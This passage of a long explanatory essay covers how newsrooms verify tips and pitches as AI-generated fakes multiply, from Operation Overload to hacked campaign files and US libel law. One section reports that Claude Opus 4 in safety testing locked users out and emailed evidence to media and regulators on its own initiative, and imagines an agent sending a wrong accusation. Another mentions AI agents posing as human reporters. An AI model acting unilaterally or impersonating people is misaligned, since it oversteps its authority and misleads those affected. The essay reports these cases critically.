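Payment records exposed Blanchard at *Wired*, but two weeks too late. The magazine could have caught her before publication by asking for payment details when it commissioned the story. But Press Gazette confirmed that Index on Censorship and Naked Politics had paid her, so somebody was able to receive the money. Propagandists may never face this check, since they want readers and can offer a column for free. A fraudster who uses his own bank account will also pass it, unless somebody asks why the name on the account differs from the byline.

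AI policies did the least to stop deliberate deception. Around October 2025, *Undark* began requiring everyone using its submission portal to tick a box confirming they had read its policy, which bans AI-generated text in pitches as well as drafts. Zeller writes that this has made no difference, and AI-written pitches have kept coming, including from journalists and academics with recognisable names. PeaceVoice also tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions after the Hoskins column, but people willing to invent an American columnist will also ignore a rule against using AI.

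Such rules can still be useful with real writers. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its policy. The *Sydney Morning Herald* removed an academic's article after she admitted to using AI. Both disputes concerned how a known person worked. Software can't reliably settle such disputes either, since two detectors cleared Blanchard's story while another flagged the draft from the false Williams.

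For reported articles, the best safeguard is probably to check the reporting. An editor can ask every contributor, famous or unknown, for interview notes and contact details, then phone a few of the people quoted. This would very likely have stopped most of Blanchard's work. It would not have stopped an accurate article under a stolen name or an opinion column with no sources to phone, so editors also need to check who wrote those.

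### Newcomers and writers who have to hide

Brendan Maher, the features editor of *Nature*, received a pitch from the fake Williams and was among those who alerted the real one. He told Zeller that he most hates the harm the fraud does to junior people in the field. "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me," he said.

An editor who requires clips out of mistrust may turn away mostly honest writers. Suppose 100 strangers send pitches, 30 of them false. Of the 70 honest writers, 20 have never published anything, while 25 of the 30 frauds have clips, either from pieces they placed earlier or taken from someone else. Requiring clips excludes 20 honest writers and only 5 frauds, so the share of false pitches rises from 30% to 33%. This happens only if frauds have clips more often than honest writers do, which is likely if the frauds are impostors but unlikely if they are teenagers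 making a first attempt.

Editors can spare newcomers some of this by choosing the ideas first and checking the writers afterwards. A magazine that gets 100 pitches and wants five then has to make only five calls. A beginner who has done her research should do well in a call, because she can show what she knows. The call is also fairer to her than a search for her name, which would find almost nothing. But Maher's difficulty starts earlier, when an editor with a full inbox decides which strangers' pitches to read.

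Writers abroad can fail all the usual tests for innocent reasons. A reporter in a country under banking sanctions may have no account that a Western payroll system accepts and, like Blanchard, ask to be paid in an unusual way. Her connection may be too poor for video. If English is her third language, she may have a chatbot correct her pitch, which *Undark*'s policy forbids. The young woman in Pakistan fitted much of this description. Editors could distinguish her from a capable reporter using the same software only by talking to her, which they had to insist on doing.

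The conflict is sharpest for people in danger. An Iranian journalist who criticises her government from Tehran may need to use a false name, hide her location and have no social media history. She then looks more suspicious than Hoskins, who had a biography and four social media accounts. She also has good reason not to give an unfamiliar editor her details, because security-linked operators are using AI to unmask anonymous accounts.

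A newsroom can publish a writer under a pseudonym while knowing who she is, and tell readers that it has changed her name. If it is too risky for the newsroom to know her identity, someone both sides trust can vouch for her, such as an exiled former colleague. That person must have met her in person, and the editor must find them independently, because the operators who invented seven journalists could also have invented a colleague to recommend them. The editor can also start with a short piece whose facts the newsroom can confirm elsewhere, but this takes longer, and the writer may not have the time during a war.

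## How many submissions are automated, and what sorting them costs

Phoning a source's colleagues or a writer's interviewees takes hours, so a newsroom can do it for only a few of the messages it receives. The protection these checks offer therefore depends partly on how many messages arrive and how many are fake. Nobody seems to have counted the forged tips that reach newsrooms, but there are better figures for publicists' pitches, which are easier to count.

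### Opinions about AI-written pitches

In January and February 2026, Cision surveyed 1,899 people in 19 markets, including reporters, influencers and bloggers, about AI-generated pitches and press releases. Abramo (2026) reported in *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* that 53% were opposed, 25% neutral and 21% in favour. Abramo wrote from Cision's perspective and advised publicists to personalise their pitches, which Cision's software is meant to help them do.

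Journalists complained mostly about marketing talk, unsourced claims and irrelevant subjects in AI pitches, as they had about other pitches long before chatbots. When Cision asked why they rejected pitches of any kind, 82% named irrelevance. Most do not object to the technology itself. Only 21% said they did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, and 43% had used them for research or fact-checking.

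The 17% who rely on tip lines or anonymous submissions for leads would be about 320 people, if everyone answered that question. Cision did not report how many of the tips they received were genuine.

Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, surveyed 897 journalists for its 2026 report. According to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026*, 86% said that at least some of their work had begun with a publicist's pitch, and 43% said they rarely received one relevant to their beat. The same journalist could be in both groups, deleting nearly every pitch but occasionally getting a story from one, which is a reason to keep reading them.

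Press institutes have less commercial interest in their surveys, but they survey different people. For the International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), the Poynter Institute collected answers from 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026. These were 77.5% of the network's signatories, an unusually high response rate. But fact-checkers mostly examine claims already in circulation, so even a complete survey of them would reveal little about leaked documents.

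These surveys all cover publicity and journalists' opinions and experience of it, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of forged leaks. A questionnaire could not easily measure that rate either, because journalists can report only the forgeries they recognised. A newsroom would have to pick perhaps 200 tips at random and investigate every one fully. At two hours each, that would take 400 hours, most of it spent on tips the newsroom would normally delete.

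### 1.4 million answers to journalists' requests

The largest count comes from Featured, a company that runs three platforms where journalists ask for expert comment. One is Help a Reporter Out (HARO), founded in 2008. In 2023 people began flooding HARO with AI-written answers, journalists left for platforms that verify their sources, and HARO closed in 2024. Featured revived it in 2025 and began checking every answer with Pangram's AI detector.

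Pangram Labs' *How journalists feel about citing AI-generated PR, according to data* (2026) reports that the three platforms received 1,394,740 pitches in response to 42,392 requests between June 2025 and July 2026. Pangram flagged 292,895 of the pitches, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. On average, each request drew about 33 pitches, of which about 7 were flagged.

Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. But moderate errors in the detector would not change the total much. If it catches 90% of fully AI-written pitches and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share is about 22%. If it instead wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true share is about 19%.

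A bigger uncertainty is how much AI use the "fully AI-generated" category leaves out. A publicist who drafts two sentences and has a chatbot expand them, or who edits a chatbot's draft, may not be counted. Senders also have a reason to avoid the category. In company publicity that Washington City Paper carried as *AI Has Made Media Pitching Noisier and Less Effective*, Featured's chief executive, Brett Farmiloe, explains that journalists can see each pitch's score. Anyone who automates pitches can rewrite them until the score falls, or move to a platform that doesn't check. The 21% therefore probably understates total AI use on these platforms, and it can't be applied to newsrooms' own inboxes.

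The count also can't separate invented experts from real ones who used a chatbot. Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist, probably does not exist, but AI-generated quotes attributed to her appeared more than 30 times in publications including *Vice* and *Forbes*.

Featured lets journalists block the flagged pitches. The option is off by default, but 35% of a pool of more than 2,500 journalists had turned it on. This is better evidence of dislike than a survey answer, because they had to find the setting and accept that they might miss something. Blocking doesn't save them much reading, though, since a reporter who blocks the 7 flagged pitches still has 26 others to read for one quotation.

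### iLands and the agents that introduce themselves

In September 2026 journalists began complaining about emails from AI agents that openly identified themselves as such. Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Tedium, received one from "Leo Ashford", which told him that his website repeated a myth about the origin of the 404 error page and offered to do his research. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) says he received more than a dozen such offers in three days, typically for about $25. They all came from the domain of iLands, a startup that gives AI agents the means to find work online.

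An iLands agent starts with a supply of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and has to pay real money for more once they run out. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists what agents had offered the technology site 404 Media, including a fact-check for $20 and descriptions of footage from exposed surveillance cameras. Some emails were labelled as tips, including one with the subject line "Story tip: AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". That tip appears to have been accurate, and 404 Media did in effect publish the story.

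Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails from AI agents in a week. Most referred to his research and then asked for money in some way. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to him and wrote that the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If that is right, nobody planned the 40 emails, and many agents that needed money separately identified Sebo as a promising recipient. A human spammer usually has one list and some idea of how often he has used it, whereas each of these agents may have sent only one polite email.

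iLands added an unsubscribe link, which 404 Media confirmed, and Tang said the company was working on limits and on ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. The agents did not only write to large outlets. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, describes a request to Rascal, a small site about tabletop games, from a game designer called Valdris that wanted to announce a five-page adventure about a singing mushroom hill. In December, the Dublin InQuirer, a local newspaper, ran a column by Neylon (2026), in *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks*, whose headline adds that they also lectured her on ethics.

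When the newsletter The Media Copilot advertised for a freelance writer, at least four applicants identified themselves as AI agents. In *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, Pachal (2026) describes accepting an offer from one of them, Ash, to write a sample. Ash delivered a 500-word guide within a day, and Pachal judged it potentially publishable after a full fact-check and some editing. Another applicant, Winnie, claimed it could interview people for case studies. By its own account, it had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations, arranged no interviews and received one reply, from Pachal.

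That is one agent's report on itself, and people might have answered a better-known publication. But Pachal cites University of Arizona researchers who found, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, that disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust, even in a scheduling email. He contrasts Winnie with agents that posed as human reporters for an outlet called The Wire by Acutus and got quotes from real experts.

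This gives whoever runs an agent a good reason to hide what it is. The iLands emails are tiresome but easy to deal with, because blocking the company's domain removes nearly all of them. An editor can't use a similar rule to block an operation like Bogus Bylines, which presented its columnists as Americans. So the agents that journalists have complained about most are probably the least dangerous of those that contact them.

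### When nobody asked the model to send a tip

A model may also write to a newspaper without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes tests in which the model worked in a simulated company whose staff were doing something seriously wrong. The testers gave it the means to act on a computer and told it to take initiative. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to the media and law enforcement. In one case, it tried to tell the US Food and Drug Administration that data from a drug trial had been falsified.

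The companies and crimes were fictional, and the instructions were unusual. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. A newsroom could then receive a tip that is wrong even though nobody lied.

Suppose the water utility has an AI agent tidy the laboratory's records. The agent finds no lead tests for the primary school and emails the newspaper a copy of the log. The log is genuine, the utility's mail server signed the email, and the agent can immediately answer the reporter's question about the sample number. But the laboratory's equipment was broken that year, so an outside company did the tests and kept the results in its own system, which the agent could not open. The source and the document pass every check, even though the accusation that the school's water wasn't tested is false.

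A technician in the same position would probably have known about the broken equipment. She would also have had a good reason to ask a colleague before writing to a newspaper, because she could lose her job. The agent takes no comparable risk, so its accusation is weak evidence that it has checked. The reporter should ask which records the agent could not see, and then ask the utility to respond to the accusation. In this case, the utility can send the outside company's results the same afternoon.

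### Operation Overload

Some senders want newsrooms to spend time checking their fakes. *Operation Overload* (2024), a report by the Finnish organisation CheckFirst with the group Reset Tech, describes one such campaign. Pro-Russian operators made false videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti and spread them on Telegram, X and websites they controlled. Then, posing as concerned members of the public, they asked journalists to check the material. More than 800 organisations received these requests by email or on social media.

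A journalist who looked into such a fake would find it in several places, which made it seem important. The operators benefited if she wasted a morning on it. They could also benefit if she published an article debunking it, because her readers would then learn of a claim they might never have seen. The operators may have been counting on such articles, which newsrooms normally consider a success. CheckFirst now advises journalists not to report on isolated fakes without explaining the campaign behind them.

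In September 2024, after obtaining a larger dataset, CheckFirst reported that newsrooms and fact-checkers had received around 71,000 of the emails since January. Nearly 250 organisations had received them, more than twelve times as many as CheckFirst had known about in June. The dataset also showed that someone had sent emails from a residential internet address in Russia.

The latest figures, from a third report published in June 2025, show that CheckFirst had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024. The fakes used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. CheckFirst thought the campaign had grown in volume and complexity, and found the operators using more AI. The 700 can't be compared with the 71,000, which is CheckFirst's figure for how many emails the operators had sent, not how many it had recorded.

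The average recipient in the 2024 figures got about 284 emails in roughly nine months, or one a day. An organisation that investigated each for two hours would have spent 568 hours, about 14 working weeks, while one that recognised them on sight and deleted each in ten seconds would have spent 47 minutes. Most organisations were presumably in between, and closer to the lower figure once they knew what the emails were. Debunk.org's *Operation “Overload”* analysed 120 emails the group had received, which was useful research but took time the group could have spent on something else.

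For *Operation Overload in SEE*, SEE Check interviewed fact-checkers in southeastern Europe about how they learned to recognise these emails. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf said her colleagues at first mistook a few for real inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje noticed that the emails always came in English and used the same excited words, such as "scandal" and "shock". Fact-checkers warned each other, collected examples for CheckFirst, and soon stopped losing much time to the emails. Ilić worried more about newsrooms outside fact-checking networks, which might not recognise them.

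Sharing warnings worked partly because the emails were so alike. An AI agent could write to each newsroom in that newsroom's language, mention a story it ran last week and never use the same sentence twice. Recipients would then have less to compare, although they would all still receive links to the same videos, since the operators want those to spread. Sharing warnings doesn't help when a hoaxer sends a forged memo about one water utility to a single newspaper, because no other newsroom has seen it.

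### What a filter does with ten times as many fakes

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens when such individual forgeries become more common. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 tips containing serious accusations, of which 5 are real and 95 are fake. An editor or a program sorts them first and does it quite well, passing 90% of the real tips and only 10% of the fakes. A reporter then spends two hours checking each tip that passes.

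On average, 4.5 real tips and 9.5 fakes get through, so 32% of what the reporter checks is real. Suppose AI makes fakes so easy to produce that 950 arrive instead of 95, while the number of real tips stays at 5.

| | 95 fakes | 950 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Real tips that pass | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fakes that pass | 9.5 | 95 |
| Share of passed tips that are real | 32% | 4.5% |
| Hours of checking | 28 | 199 |
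| Hours for each real tip found | 6 | 44 |

The filter works as well as before. It passes 90% of real tips and 10% of fakes, so it multiplies the odds that a tip is real by 9. At first those odds were 5 to 95, and the filter raised them to about 1 to 2. With 950 fakes, they start at 5 to 950, and the filter raises them only to about 1 to 21. To get back to 28 hours, it would have to pass only 1% of fakes while still passing 90% of real tips. That would be a tenfold improvement, and forgers can also use AI to improve.

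A thousand serious tips is a plausible number for a large newspaper, since *The New York Times* received 100 or more tips of all kinds each day even before AI could write them.

The estimate is pessimistic partly because it allows the full two hours for every passed tip. The reporter could first ask each of the 99.5 senders whether a colleague can help, the question that stumped the Uber Eats hoaxer. If asking takes ten minutes a tip and eliminates nine fakes in ten, the reporter spends about 17 hours on it and has 14 tips left to check fully. The total is then 45 hours instead of 199. But if the question frightens off a third of the real sources, the newspaper finds 3 real tips instead of 4.5. An AI agent can also answer within seconds and keep answering for as long as the reporter asks, which makes this first step take longer.

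The fakes may also arrive in recognisable batches, like the Overload emails, in which case hundreds take little more time to sort than one. The table applies to fakes that have nothing in common. Nobody knows how many fakes of this kind newsrooms receive, and the example is not a forecast. It does illustrate, with numbers, Alexios Mantzarlis's point about the Uber Eats hoax that fakes take up reporters' time even when nobody publishes them.

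### Small newsrooms and unknown senders

The number of fakes a newsroom receives depends little on the size of its staff, because adding another address takes a sender almost no effort. A newspaper with 200 reporters could handle the 199 hours if each gave up one. At a local paper with five reporters, each would have to give up about 40 hours, a full working week. Long before that, the editor would stop reading tips from strangers or close the tip line. Yet a technician at a regional water utility would most likely write to a local paper, and often only a local paper would send somebody to the school.

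Newsrooms also have fewer outside fact-checkers to turn to. The Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters’ Lab 2026 census* (2026) reports that 10 fact-checking projects opened in 2025, while more than 30 stopped posting. There were 441 projects at the end of the year and 437 on 1 June 2026. Reporters’ Lab (2026), the research centre at Duke University that keeps the count, puts the net loss for 2025 at 23, compared with a net gain of 79 in 2019. Money was a large part of the reason; the Irish outlet Logically Facts, for example, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Automated submissions did not cause these closures, but fewer organisations are left to warn others when the next campaign of such submissions begins.

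A newsroom that keeps its tip line open still has to decide whose messages to read. Suppose the newspaper in the example has only the original 28 hours. If it picks 14 of the 99.5 passed tips at random, it will find an average of 0.6 real tips. If 2 of the 5 real tips come from people its reporters already know, reading those first takes four hours and finds both. Any sensible editor would do that, and many would then be tempted to skip the rest.

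At least one reporter has already come close to this with publicists. In *Pulling up the journalism drawbridge*, Mendel (2026) quotes a technology journalist who uses an AI agent, Claude Duet, to sort pitches and thinks he may never look at a pitch email again once it has learned his preferences. He already ignored publicists he didn't know, especially those with Gmail addresses, and their calls went to voicemail. He was more open to people he had met at conferences.

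Mendel works in public relations and has obvious reasons to dislike agents that filter journalists' email. But he used to be a reporter, and remembers getting 200 emails on some days and more than 500 on the day of a British budget. He accepts that filtering is necessary, but objects that an agent trained on a journalist's past choices will keep selecting the kinds of people and stories the journalist already trusts. It will probably learn those preferences well, since there are plenty of old emails to learn from. It has few examples of unfamiliar people with important stories, because such people rarely write and the journalist may have missed some who did.

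The rules were meant to screen publicists, but the water technician would fail most of them. She writes from a Gmail address because the utility can read her work account. She has never met a journalist and does not go to conferences, and if she phones, she may not want to leave a message. If the filter rejects a publicist, he loses a mention for a client and can pitch another story tomorrow, but the technician may have only one story and may not dare to try again.

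An editor who wants to stay reachable can reserve some hours for tips from strangers. In the example, 2.7 real tips from strangers pass the filter along with 95 fakes, so the newspaper would spend about 72 hours for each real tip it found. A national newspaper might accept that for a story about children drinking untested water. A local paper could accept it perhaps a few times a year, or it could share the work with a larger newsroom if the two agree beforehand on who may learn the source's name.

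## Deciding whether to publish when doubt remains

A reporter can run every check she has time for and still not know whether a memo is genuine. Suppose the water memo matches the utility's real ones in layout and numbering, and the school caretaker doesn't remember any samplers coming that year. But the manager won't say whether he wrote it, and the courier company has thrown away its log for March. The reporter thinks there is about an 80% chance that the accusation is true. Her editor has to decide what to print.

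He can hold the story while she keeps reporting. This makes most sense when a mistake would do serious harm, as it would to the head of the laboratory, whom the memo accuses of neglecting children's safety. But if the accusation is true, the children go on drinking untested water while he waits.

The editor could limit the story to what the newspaper has confirmed without the memo. The caretaker saw nobody take samples, and the utility has declined to produce a result for that year. Both facts hold even if the memo is forged, so he doesn't have to determine whether it is authentic. But they may not be enough for a story, and a writer who believes the memo may still hint at its accusation.

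If the sender's motive looks like the bigger story, the editor can report on the leak and leave out the contents. That would work for a memo that a rival bidder for the utility's contract apparently forged. It works badly when the memo accuses one named person, because readers will want to know what the accusation is, and telling them spreads it.

Or he can publish the memo and state his doubts. He would need a very strong public interest reason, such as a danger to the children too urgent for another week of checking. BuzzFeed News published the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Donald Trump and Russia, this way in 2017. Ben Smith, its editor at the time, recalls in the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?* (2024) that BuzzFeed posted the dossier as a PDF with a link to an article explaining that nobody had verified it, but "the PDF takes on a life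 of its own".

How sure an editor should be before publishing depends on how much harm a false story would do compared with the good a true one would do. If the good is B and the harm is H, publishing does more good than harm on average only if the chance that the story is true exceeds H / (B + H). Suppose a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good. The editor then has to be more than 90% sure, so an editor who is 80% sure shouldn't publish yet. If the harm were only twice the good, the threshold would be about 67%, and 80% would be enough. Nobody can measure B and H, and the formula only compares publishing now with never publishing. An editor can usually wait a week, which is worth doing if more reporting is likely to change the editor's confidence much.

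### "Robert" and the Trump campaign files

In 2024 three American newsrooms had to decide whether to publish documents they had already authenticated. On 22 July Politico began receiving emails from someone who called himself Robert and used an AOL address. He sent a 271-page dossier on JD Vance's weaknesses as a running mate and part of a similar file on Marco Rubio. Donald Trump's presidential campaign had compiled the Vance dossier from public sources in February. *The Washington Post* received the Vance dossier on 8 August, and *The New York Times* said it had similar material.

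According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Should the media report on hacked campaign documents?* (2024), Robert told the *Post* that he was in a "vulnerable position in the campaign" but refused to talk by phone. When Politico asked how he had got the files, he advised its reporters not to be curious. Neither outlet knew who Robert was. Bauder (2024) reported in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won't print leaked* that Politico and the *Post* each had independent confirmation from two people that the documents were authentic.

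On 9 August Microsoft disclosed that Iranian hackers had used a former adviser's email account to target a senior official in a presidential campaign. The next day the Trump campaign said it was the victim. Politico and the *Post* published stories about the apparent hack that day, and the *Times* followed on Monday. All three described the files in broad terms and withheld the details.

Politico said its editors found the origin of the documents more newsworthy than their contents. The *Times* would not discuss its reasons. The *Post*'s executive editor, Matt Murray, said he suspected a foreign actor of trying to cause mischief, and that the dossier "didn't seem fresh or new enough" to publish. He added that the *Post* had no blanket policy against hacked material. His comments appear in Anchorage Daily News' *Why newsrooms haven't published leaked Trump campaign documents* (2024), a reprint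 of the *Post*'s own report.

Robert kept looking. On 18 September he wrote to Judd Legum, who runs the newsletter Popular Information, and eventually sent him the Vance dossier, files on two other possible running mates and a dozen emails. He also sent a letter that one of Trump's lawyers had written to three people at the *Times*, dated three days earlier and never made public. Popular Information's *The Trump campaign is still being hacked* (2024) describes how Legum gave the letter to Ben Smith, who confirmed it with someone at the *Times* who had seen it. The check did not depend on Robert or the campaign. Because the letter was so recent, confirming it also showed that somebody was still stealing the campaign's mail.

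Legum decided not to publish the documents. He thought some had news value, but not enough to justify invading people's privacy and perhaps encouraging more thefts.

Ken Klippenstein, the independent journalist who debunked the forged intelligence report a month later, disagreed and published the Vance dossier on 26 September. He told readers that Iran had reportedly hacked it and that other journalists had turned it down. X suspended him because the file contained Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number, according to an X statement quoted by the Washington Examiner (2024). Substack's *Journalists must be free to publish leaked documents* defended his right to publish but not the sharing of personal information. An editor could have redacted those details in a few minutes without removing anything readers needed.

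The day after Klippenstein published the leaked Vance dossier, a court unsealed charges against three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards over the hack of the Trump campaign, according to *Indictment of Alleged Iranian Hackers of Trump Campaign Unsealed* (Pompilio, 2024). In October, an FBI agent visited Klippenstein at home to tell him he had been the target of a foreign influence campaign. He replied that he had put that in the story, according to *Journalist who published leaked Vance dossier gets visit from FBI* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2024).

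### Whether the outlets should have told more

Two academics defended the three newsrooms in Bauder's report. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who wrote a book on the 2016 hacking, thought the newsrooms were right to hold back because they did not know who had sent the files. She asked how they could rule out manipulation by the Trump campaign itself. Thomas Rid, who directs a cybersecurity institute at Johns Hopkins University, thought a foreign agent's attempt to influence the election was bigger news than anything in the files.

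Jesse Eisinger, a senior reporter and editor at ProPublica, objected that journalists who have established that material is accurate should care more about its news value than its source. "I think they overlearned the lesson of 2016," he said. Vance's old insults about Trump were easy to find, he argued, but the dossier could have shown which of them worried the campaign most, or contained something reporters had missed.

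Rid's argument is a good reason to report the hack first, but a newspaper can also run a second story about the documents. Jamieson's worry is harder to answer, because a source who sends only genuine documents can still mislead by choosing which ones to send. A newsroom can reduce that danger by telling readers that someone unknown chose them. Richard Tofel, a former president of ProPublica, warned in the *Post*'s report that printing whatever hackers send "turns the Iranians into the editor". That objection doesn't apply to Eisinger's proposal that the outlets do their own selecting. The *Times* did a little of this when it mentioned that the dossier included Vance's remarks about Trump.

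Readers probably lost little by not seeing the dossier in August, but that may not be true of everything Robert had. Reuters authenticated some of his material, according to its report *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release Trump aides' emails* (L'Orient Today, 2025). This included an email that appeared to show a financial arrangement between Trump and lawyers for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became his health secretary. An editor who judges a source by the first file he sends may miss newsworthy material in the rest.

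The source's motive also seems to have mattered more than Murray's remark about freshness suggests. Common Dreams' *Klippenstein, Musk, the Vance Dossier and a Double Standard on Leaks* points out that the *Post* reported private messages that were relevant to Vance's change of mind about Trump, and asks whether it would have done so if an Iranian had intercepted them.

### The lessons of 2016 and 2020

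The lesson Eisinger mentioned came from the emails that Russian hackers stole from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks began releasing them in October 2016, less than an hour after a recording emerged of Trump bragging about sexual assault. It published them in small batches, each of which brought new stories. Legum counts at least 199 *Times* articles about stolen emails between June and election day, and more than 50 entries on a Politico live blog in three weeks. He isn't neutral, since newspapers used some of his own messages to Podesta against him. But Kathleen Carroll, who ran AP at the time, also said at the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's event that she was now struck by how small many of the stories were; Vox, for example, covered Podesta's advice on risotto.

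Some of the coverage was wrong as well as trivial. Jamieson says outlets sometimes made the material look more damaging to Clinton than it was. Legum says the *Times* and others also treated the campaign's refusal to check 50,000 emails one by one as proof that all of them were genuine. CBS had made much the same mistake in 2004, when it took the White House's failure to dispute the Killian memos as confirmation. The DKIM signatures on Podesta's emails were much better evidence of authenticity.

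Defenders of the press note that WikiLeaks had already made the emails public, whereas Robert sent his files privately. That difference matters because readers can find a public archive even if a newspaper ignores it. But the hackers also offered material privately in 2016. Taipei Times (2017) reported that in September the site DC Leaks gave Peter Hasson of the Daily Caller password-protected access to the emails of Colin Powell, a former secretary of state. Hasson's story did not mention the growing belief that Russia was behind the theft, and he said he had not known of it.

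Four years later many editors did the opposite. When the *New York Post* reported on emails from Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, most other outlets held back for fear of a Russian operation, and Facebook and Twitter limited the story's spread. *The Washington Post* took nearly two years to confirm many of the emails, and found no evidence of a hack. Conservatives still cite the episode as proof of bias. Democrats made the reverse accusation in 2024, when Neera Tanden, an adviser to President Biden, asked whether the rule was that newspapers used hacked material only "when it hurts Dems", CNN (2024) reported.

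In October 2020, it was reasonable for editors to wait, because they could not yet authenticate the emails and an election was three weeks away. How long they waited is harder to justify. The suspicion that Russia had sent the emails was a guess about their source, and editors still needed to find out whether they were real. A newsroom that holds a story should decide who will keep working on it and when editors will review it, so that a temporary hold does not become permanent by default.

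### Written guidance

In March 2020, before the laptop appeared, Janine Zacharia, a journalist, and Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, published ten guidelines at Stanford that addressed the problem. In a text based on the guidelines, they describe the rule journalists had mostly followed since 1971, when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Journalists published a document if it was authentic and newsworthy, and treated how they got it as secondary. Zacharia and Grotto want journalists to abandon that rule for hacked material and explain near the top of the story who leaked it and why.

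Much of their advice is practical:

- When a big leak breaks, the top editor emails all staff and tells them not to post its contents live. The newsroom tells readers that it is still working out where the material came from.
- Every later story repeats a stock sentence about the source's motive, so that it doesn't drop out after the first day.
- Reporters describe disinformation in words and avoid linking to it, because links raise a page's rank in search results.

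Newsrooms find it hard to wait because each gains by publishing first while the others check, even though all of them would do better work if they all paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is a norm that everyone trusts the others to keep. Such a norm seems to have held among the three outlets in 2024. But Klippenstein did not follow it, and a source with a free email account can keep writing to journalists until he finds one who does not follow it either.

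Critics saw the guidelines as an excuse for suppressing news. Racket News' *Who Helped Overturn the "Pentagon Papers Principle"?* objects to the sentence "authentication alone is not enough to run with something". But Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation* advises editors to ask how to report newsworthy material, not whether to. Weeks before the 2020 election, Marty Baron, then the *Post*'s executive editor, linked to the guidelines in a memo telling staff to vet leaks carefully, according to Stanford Journalism Program's *Stanford playbook outlines how journalists can avoid spreading disinformation* (2022). The critics have a stronger case about how newsrooms use such advice, because an editor who wants to avoid a story can always find another question about its provenance.

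The editors at the 2024 event mostly agreed that a source's motive should influence the decision to publish but not settle it. Smith argued for an "incredibly strong presumption toward publishing". The editors also thought a newsroom that withholds documents should explain why if readers know it has them. Legum accused all three outlets of failing to explain why they treated Trump's files so differently from Clinton's.

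This guidance mostly assumes that the documents are real and the sender is malicious. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* finds that newsrooms' AI rules give priority to disclosing the use of AI, supervising the tools and checking their output, all of which apply to what the newsroom itself produces. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) notes that news organisations still have to decide on their own rules. Princeton's 2026 guide does cover forged material sent to newsrooms, but it is a university's advice, which editors don't have to follow.

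The Stanford guidelines would need at least one change for AI forgeries. They suggest telling readers early that the newsroom is investigating a leak. This makes sense when 50,000 emails are already online, but if the only copy of a forged memo is in the newspaper's inbox, an early notice that names the head of the laboratory would publicize the forgery, as the forger intended.

### When a mistake becomes libel in the United States

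An editor who prints a false accusation may have to defend it in court. In the United States, the outcome depends heavily on whom the newspaper accused. Under New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a public official can win only by showing that the newspaper knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this standard, known as "actual malice", to public figures who hold no office, according to ABA Journal.

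The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had lost a libel case against CNN, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule, and on 29 June 2026 the justices declined to hear his case. Thomas (2026) dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, calling the rule "exacting", and only Justice Gorsuch joined him. The court takes a case only if four justices want to hear it, according to the National Constitution Center's *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press*.

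In St. Amant v. Thompson (1968), the Supreme Court held that reckless disregard requires evidence that the publisher had serious doubts about the story, not just that it was careless. Failing to investigate does not prove such doubts, but a jury may infer them if the publisher relied entirely on an unverified anonymous call or had obvious reasons to distrust an informant. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the court added that deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as reckless disregard.

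Suppose a reporter notices that a leaked memo is dated March but its file was created last Thursday, and she emails her editor that it looks forged. If he prints it anyway and a public official sues, her email becomes the official's best evidence of recklessness. If nobody looked at the metadata, the newspaper was probably only careless, and the official would probably lose. Editors therefore have an incentive to skip checks, because an alarming result that nobody resolved can be worse for them in court than a check nobody ran. Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989) limits how far they can exploit this, because deliberately avoiding the truth can also show recklessness. An editor does that if he tells the reporter not to call the courier who delivered the memo, in case the answer ruins the story.

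Private people can win libel suits more easily. Since Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), states may let them recover damages for mere carelessness, and the head of a local laboratory could well count as private. Kennedy discusses this difference in *Times v. Sullivan* when writing about the first libel case *The New York Times* had lost in more than 60 years. In August 2026 a jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player whom the newspaper had falsely placed at the scene of a fatal shooting. Kennedy expects the *Times* to appeal the punitive part of the award, $7.5 million.

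Stating the doubt in the article gives a newspaper only limited protection, because the law generally holds it responsible for repeating someone else's libel. BuzzFeed won a lawsuit over the Steele dossier in 2018 because officials were already acting on the dossier, and American law protects fair reports of official action. That defence probably wouldn't cover the water memo, since no official has seen it.

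### The English defence of public interest
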